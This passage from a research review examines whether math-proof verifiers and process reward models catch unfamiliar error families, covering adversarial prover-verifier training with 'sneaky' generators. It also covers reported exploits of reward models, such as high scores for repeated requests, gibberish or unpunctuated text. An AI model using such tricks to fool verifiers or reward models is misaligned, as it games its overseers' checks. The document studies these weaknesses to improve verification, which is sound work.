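| Total | 94 | 112 | 251 |

Reasoning or structural errors appear in 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted and 84% of those that Intern-S2 accepted. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that verifiers struggle when finding an error requires looking at the whole argument. But these percentages are shares of the missed proofs, not miss rates. If most flawed proofs in the benchmark contain such errors, most of the missed proofs will too, even if a verifier catches every kind of error equally well.

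Both models judged the same proofs, so their misses can still be compared within each group. GPT-5.5 missed 68% fewer strategy errors than Intern-S2, 58% fewer structural errors and 51% fewer reasoning errors. GPT-5.5's advantage was smallest for reasoning errors, though that group mixes circular arguments with calculation slips. Assumption errors, which include misapplied theorems, had too few misses to compare.

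Kong and colleagues also conclude that a model that avoids an error in its own proofs won't necessarily detect it in proofs by others. Only two of GPT-5.5's failed proofs had structural errors, yet it missed 25 such errors as a verifier. These counts are only loosely comparable, because the flawed proofs it judged came from a different set of attempts, which may have contained far more structural errors.

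A closer comparison used the same 31 doctoral-exam problems to test both writing and checking proofs. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between skill at writing proofs and detection of flawed ones was 0.78. Models that wrote better proofs also tended to accept fewer valid ones (correlation −0.49), so they may have caught more flawed proofs partly because they were stricter. Proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with balanced F1, so it can't substitute for a base verifier's score here either.

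In the same project, Kong and colleagues trained a verifier that would suit a held-out test. They started from Intern-S2 and used about 2,000 expert annotations, plus about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. The reward depended on the verifier's reasons as well as its verdict. Detection rose from 51.6% to 77.0% and false rejections fell from 23.9% to 18.6%, which raised *d*′ from 0.75 to about 1.63. The run that rewarded only verdicts and used less data reached 0.85. Kong and colleagues describe the result as generalization to unseen proofs, though the test had only 94. They don't report the trained verifier's misses by error group. Those figures would show what full training adds for each group, and retraining without one error type would complete the held-out test.

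### Large differences between kinds of flawed proof

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences using proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software can check every step. The benchmark has 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs, 50 for each of five ways of producing the incorrect one. A model gets credit only if it picks the correct proof in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

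| Incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small change to a correct proof | 46% | 44% | 28% | 16% |
| Comments that defend the error | 52% | 44% | 34% | 24% |
| Python code instead of Lean | 72% | 96% | 100% | 48% |
| Typical mistakes by proof-writing models | 50% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| Long, elaborate argument | 60% | 20% | 2% | 10% |

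CompassJudger, a model trained to compare answers, got every Python pair right but only one of the 50 pairs with a long incorrect proof. A model can recognise Python without understanding the proof. The 2% score on long proofs is well below chance, so the model probably systematically prefers the longer proof or the proof in a particular position. This is consistent with the idea that a verifier can learn cues that work for some errors and mislead it on others.

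The work by Ulusan and colleagues provides little evidence about transfer between error families, however. They didn't train a verifier or hold anything out, and most of their categories describe how they produced or disguised an error, so a long proof and a short one might fall into different categories even though both misapply the same lemma.

They also report that models specialised in writing Lean proofs were the worst at judging them. This seems to support Kong and colleagues' conclusion, but one of those models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, mostly picked whichever proof came first. It was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so its low score is not reliable evidence of how well it recognises errors.

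### Requiring every step to pass

Some verifiers are designed to try to rely less on errors being familiar. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), a prompted agent tries to expand each step of a proof into a more detailed argument. It lists what the step uses from earlier in the proof, what it uses from outside the proof and what is routine. For each outside result, the agent must give a proof or a precise source and explain why the result applies.

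The agent marks a step as verified if the expanded argument works and as flawed if it can identify a specific error. Otherwise the step stays open. If five further attempts in a row make no progress, the agent rejects the proof. It can therefore reject a proof without recognising what is wrong with it, which could help with an unfamiliar kind of error. Balcan and colleagues' cautious learner has a similar advantage, but both can reject valid steps they cannot confirm.

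Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge. A flawed proof counted as caught only if the method also located an error. The figures are averages over three trials:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
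| Step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent caught all ten flawed proofs, but with so few, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 69% to 100%. It did no better overall than the same model reading one sentence at a time, since it caught one more flawed proof but also rejected one more valid one. Sun attributes the agent's false rejections to unstated conventions. In one case, it rejected a proof that relied on an unstated property of a group that specialists take for granted.

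The proofs may also have been familiar to the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects that its training included public discussions of First Proof. For the other models, Sun discarded and repeated any run whose log showed direct exposure to such material, but this can't rule out exposure during training.

Sun didn't test the agent on unseen error families. The agent had no verifier training, so no family could be held out of it, and the main results aren't broken down by error type. The agent was also instructed to check whether each outside theorem applies, which is how one would catch a misapplied lemma. A fairer test of the design would remove that instruction and see whether requiring a detailed argument still exposes the error.

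### Separate models for proposing and validating errors

OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues introduced in October 2026, has the opposite default and accepts a proof unless it can confirm a specific error. A proposer splits the solution into two parts, then splits each part again, and lists possible errors at every level, including the whole solution. A validator receives the full solution with one proposed error and votes 16 times on whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of confirming votes that any proposed error receives.

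The next table gives detection rates at a false-rejection rate of no more than 5%, using gpt-oss-120b for both components.

| Method | Putnam problems | *Hard2Verify* | Research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify, untrained | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Separating the two tasks helped on all three sets, even without training. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test sets, so all these rates may be somewhat higher than they would be on new proofs. They also applied OSVerify, with stronger models, to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found expert-confirmed mistakes in all of them, although the main conclusions held after revision. The method can therefore find natural errors in research, but nobody can calculate its detection rate without a full list of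 the mistakes in those papers.

The validator was trained on proposed errors in Putnam, olympiad and OPC proofs. Training raised detection by 19.2 points on other Putnam problems and by 4.3 points on the research-level proofs, a benchmark not used in training. On *Hard2Verify*, detection fell by 1.5 points. The untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors the proposer found there, so training could add little.

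Nie and colleagues tested the validator on an unseen benchmark but not on unseen error families. They didn't sort the training errors by family. Research-level proofs can contain the same logical gaps and misapplied theorems as competition proofs, so the smaller gain on research-level proofs could come from unfamiliar errors, harder mathematics or errors that the proposer never suggested.

The design makes a held-out test easier to interpret. Since the proposer has no verifier training, an evaluator could remove examples of misapplied lemmas from the validator's training alone and measure each component separately. Suppose the proposer suggests the real error in 70% of proofs that misapply a lemma, and the validator confirms 80% of those suggestions. The system then catches 56% of the proofs for the right reason. If leaving the family out of training lowered the validator's confirmation rate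 to 40%, the additional misses would come from the validator. If the rate stayed near 80%, most of the misses would come from the proposer.

A validator may transfer to a new error family more easily than an ordinary verifier, because a proposal such as "this function has no derivative at 0" specifies what to check. But it might learn to accept proposals because they sound specific, so the test also needs false proposals about the held-out family.

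## Testing verifiers trained against an adversarial prover

When an adversarial prover writes the training errors, nobody chooses the error families. The prover is trained to write flawed reasoning that the verifier accepts, the verifier trains on the results, and the cycle repeats many times. If the verifier accepts sign errors early on, the prover will write more of them and may never produce a circular argument. Circular arguments then become a held-out family by accident, and nobody will know unless someone labels the prover's errors by family.

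### How APRM trains its verifier

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator and a process reward model (PRM) against each other and called the result an adversarially trained PRM (APRM). Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B. The generator is trained to alter one step of a correct solution from the MATH training set so that the step is wrong but the PRM labels it correct. The PRM receives the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, then labels the new step correct or incorrect.

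| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

Training alternates between the two models, with five updates to one while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's training steps come from the original solutions, and half come from current and past versions of the generator so that the PRM doesn't forget earlier errors.

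In one published example, the generator corrupts a solution to a problem about a die whose numbers change after the first roll. After 500 training steps, it miscounts the odd faces. After 3,000 steps, its arithmetic is right, but it averages the probabilities for two cases as if they were equally likely and gets 1/4 instead of 2/9.

A program, not a large language model, decides whether each new step is wrong. It first checks that the step is similar to the original in length, meaning and wording. It then checks whether the formulas or numerical values have changed, and looks for invalid algebra, violated theorem conditions and inconsistent units.

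This oracle makes labelling easy, but it favours errors that are small edits to the original step. An error that needs a rewritten argument differs too much to qualify, and one that leaves the formula unchanged may look correct. The earlier proof that 12 divides *N* relied on 3 and 4 having no common factor. If the generator replaces them with 2 and 6, the conclusion stays the same and only the check on theorem conditions could find the error. The paper doesn't explain how the program would identify those conditions. If the oracle labelled the step correct, the generator would lose a point for writing it and the PRM would gain one for accepting it.

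It is also unclear how strict the oracle is in practice. The published rule appears to require a step to fail every check, which few errors would do. After 3,000 steps, the wording of the die example looks much further from the original than the published limit allows.

### What the accuracy gains measure

Juneja and colleagues tested APRM by using it to guide other models' problem solving, with up to five attempts at each step. They report that the solvers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with ReST-MCTS, the strongest existing PRM in their comparison. The reported gain was 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance-exam problems unlike those in training.

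The scores in their main table give somewhat different figures. Averaged over the four solvers, APRM's advantage over ReST-MCTS is:

| Benchmark | Difference in solver accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| MATH500 (similar to the training problems) | −0.9 |
| JEEBench | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.2 |
| AIME25 | +2.6 |
| AMC | +1.6 |
| Average | +2.3 |

The reported 5.3 may therefore refer to OlympiadBench. On either set of figures, APRM helped on new problems, but solutions to new problems can contain familiar errors, so the gains don't measure detection of new error families. Rejecting fewer valid steps would also raise solver accuracy. A misapplied lemma that leads to the right answer doesn't lower solver accuracy when only the answer counts.

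A test on human-labelled steps from PRM800K is closer to a held-out test. APRM had the highest accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of the methods compared, but Juneja and colleagues didn't divide the errors by family.

### The theorem conditions that APRM missed

When Juneja and colleagues examined APRM's failures, they found that it repeatedly accepted theorems applied without their conditions, or misapplied lemmas. One solution used the alternating series test on the series with terms

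(−1)^⌊√*n*⌋ / √*n*

where ⌊√*n*⌋ is √*n* rounded down. The test requires the sign to switch at every term, but here the first three terms are negative, the next five are positive, and so on. Another solution applied Jensen's inequality to *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*²) for values of *x* up to 3. The argument needs *f* to be concave throughout that range, and it is concave only up to √3. The claim was true anyway, because *f*(*x*) is never more than 1/2.

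Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced such errors, perhaps because the underlying model was too small. This would be a coverage gap, since the PRM would have had few examples to learn from, while the much larger models whose solutions it judged made these errors naturally. The training problems may also have contributed. MATH consists of school competition problems, few of which use theorems like the alternating series test, so the generator had few such steps to corrupt.

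One of APRM's successes also fits this explanation. It rejected a solution that cancelled *x* − 1 from a fraction and then set *x* = 1, which amounts to dividing by zero. The oracle explicitly checks for division by zero, so the generator could be rewarded for this type of error during training.

But a few cases can't establish a coverage gap. The paper gives no miss rates by family, so APRM might miss misapplied lemmas at the same rate as other errors. The PRM may also be too small to learn the theorems' conditions, however many examples it is trained on. And the generator may have produced some misapplication errors, since averaging two probabilities with equal weights in the die example is arguably a misapplied rule.

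The solution in the series example also claims that the series converges absolutely, which is false, and APRM missed that too, so its failure there wasn't specific to theorem conditions. The paper wrongly describes the convergence as conditional. The series diverges, because each run of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2 in absolute value.

A controlled hold-out could separate these explanations. The evaluator would train three versions of APRM and test them on the same misapplied lemmas at the same false-rejection rate. With invented detection rates, the results might be:

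| Change to the PRM's training errors | If the problem is coverage | If the PRM lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all misapplied lemmas | 30% | 30% |
| Also replace 1,000 of the remaining errors with checked misapplied lemmas | 60% | 32% |
| Also replace 1,000 of the remaining errors with checked errors from other families | 31% | 31% |

The last row shows whether any improvement comes from better labels or from a new source of errors. The same people or model should therefore produce both sets of replacements.

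Juneja and colleagues also found that a larger generator raised solver accuracy more than a larger PRM did. They suggest that larger generators expose the PRM to a wider range of errors. Labelling the errors in both generators' output by family would test this directly.

### When an attack stops working

An adversary's failure to fool a verifier can be weaker evidence of general robustness than it seems. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked models that score replies to general requests. They rewarded their adversary most for replies that the target model scored high and a second reward model scored low. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the sampled attacks on three leading reward models worked. The models had very different weaknesses. One rewarded replies that repeated the request, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a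 long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 adversarial examples to the training data of a smaller reward model, retrained it from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the same attack procedure no longer succeeded.

The reward model might have become robust in general, since a language model trained against its scores, without the adversary's reward, took about three times as many steps to start exploiting them.

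The retraining might also have fixed only the weaknesses that this procedure can find. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. The procedure also depends on the two reward models disagreeing. If two proof verifiers both accept misapplied lemmas, the adversary is not rewarded for exposing the error. The attack could then fail completely even though the verifier still misses the whole family.

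An adversary that rarely wins can also provide poor training data. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a step-level critic against a "sneaky generator". After one round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding data from those games lowered the critic's accuracy on *ProcessBench* from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same generator beat an earlier critic 32.5% of the time, and training on those games instead raised accuracy to 77.7%.

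The critic also became more lenient on long solutions written by reasoning models. Over the course of training, its detection rate on these solutions fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, while its false-rejection rate fell from 54.1% to 31.8%. The corresponding *d*′ rose from about 0.26 to 0.54, so the critic got better at separating correct steps from incorrect ones even though it caught fewer errors.

### Prover-verifier games

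Earlier work measured robustness by how long an adversary needed to fool the verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers on solutions to grade-school problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for convincing correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover for convincing wrong ones. Each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.

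New sneaky provers had to train longer to fool verifiers from later rounds. Two of the three attacks used reward formulas that were not used to train the verifiers, so the robustness carried over to some new adversaries. But these adversaries could have made the same kinds of errors as the earlier provers. Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete". They also suspect that under one of the reward formulas, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which a verifier could use to tell them apart.

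The labels in these games depended only on the final answer. A solution that misapplied a theorem but reached the right answer counted as correct, so training did not reward the verifier for rejecting it.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), one model solves a problem and another rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The sneaky version of the rewriting model needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which Kim and Lee interpret as a sign of greater robustness. They didn't test detection by error family.

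How far such results extend depends on which adversaries the researchers tried. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a verifier without adversarial training rejected 94% of wrong answers from one deceptive prover and 91% from another, but according to the paper, these rates cover only the two specified strategies, not every adaptive prover. Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Strategies to Break Judges* that verifier weaknesses found on some proofs carried over to unseen proofs.

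### A protocol for adversarial training

The standard hold-out procedure needs several changes when the training errors come from an adversary:

1. Before training, collect test proofs for every family from sources other than the adversary, including natural errors.
2. In each round, have two people independently label a random sample of the adversary's errors. Record each family's share and how often its errors fool the verifier.
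3. Replace the held-out family's proofs in the verifier's training data with errors from other families, so that the total stays the same.
4. Give the adversary no reward for errors in the held-out family.
5. Train a non-adversarial verifier from the same starting model, with the same valid proofs and number of updates. Give it equally many flaws, in the same mix of families, from a generator that has never trained against a verifier.
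6. Train both kinds of verifier again with the held-out family included, then compare all four with the base verifier at the same false-rejection rate.

Without step 4, the adversary would probably concentrate on the held-out family, because the verifier never learns to catch it. Suppose misapplied lemmas make up 2,000 of 10,000 errors in the first round and 6,000 of 10,000 in a later one. A filter that removes 95% of them in both rounds would let through 100 and then 300, so their share of the remaining errors would rise from about 1% to 7%.

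Step 4 can also train the adversary to exploit the filter. If the filter classifies some misapplied lemmas as unjustified steps, those errors still earn rewards, and the adversary will learn to write more of them. People should therefore keep checking samples of what the filter lets through. If they find no misapplied lemmas in a random sample of 300, the true share could still be about 1%, or 80 in a training set of 8,000.

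In Chen and colleagues' method, the generator chooses from five listed error types before writing each error, so an evaluator could try to hold out one type by removing it from the list. But "logical error" and "incorrect rules, formulas or properties" overlap, so the generator could still write misapplied lemmas under another type. The method also keeps an error only if a solver that usually succeeded from the original step never reaches the right answer from the new one. This filter discards many misapplied lemmas with true conclusions, whatever their label.

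Labelling each round also shows whether the adversary has collapsed onto a few families. The effective number of families is

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

where each *p* is a family's share of the errors. Four equal families give 4. If one family makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, the result is about 1.4, although all four still appear.

Juneja and colleagues try to prevent collapse by penalising the generator for moving too far from its starting behaviour and rewarding varied output. They prove that the ideal generator under such a penalty gives every possible error some chance of appearing, but that chance can be tiny. With both terms at their published strength of 0.01, two errors that start equally likely would end up with a ratio of

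*e*^(0.1/0.02) ≈ 148 to 1

if one fools the PRM 10 percentage points more often than the other. A family can therefore remain possible in theory and be almost absent from training.

The number of families may fall because the verifier has learned to catch all but one, which is a good result, or because the adversary found one successful trick early and stopped exploring. The fixed test proofs help distinguish these cases, since detection on the abandoned families should be high only if the verifier learned to catch them. Repeating the test each round also shows whether that detection later declines.

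The comparison with a non-adversarial verifier shows whether the adversary improves transfer or only writes better training examples. Suppose the base verifier detects 35% of misapplied lemmas and the trained verifiers achieve these invented rates:

| Training errors | Held-out | Full-training | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial | 37% | 60% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 45% | 65% | 0.33 |

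If the differences are larger than chance would explain, adversarial training helped the verifier catch an error family it hadn't trained on. If the adversarial held-out verifier had scored 37% instead, the adversary's misapplied lemmas would have been better training examples, but its other errors would have been no more useful than ordinary errors for learning to catch misapplied lemmas.
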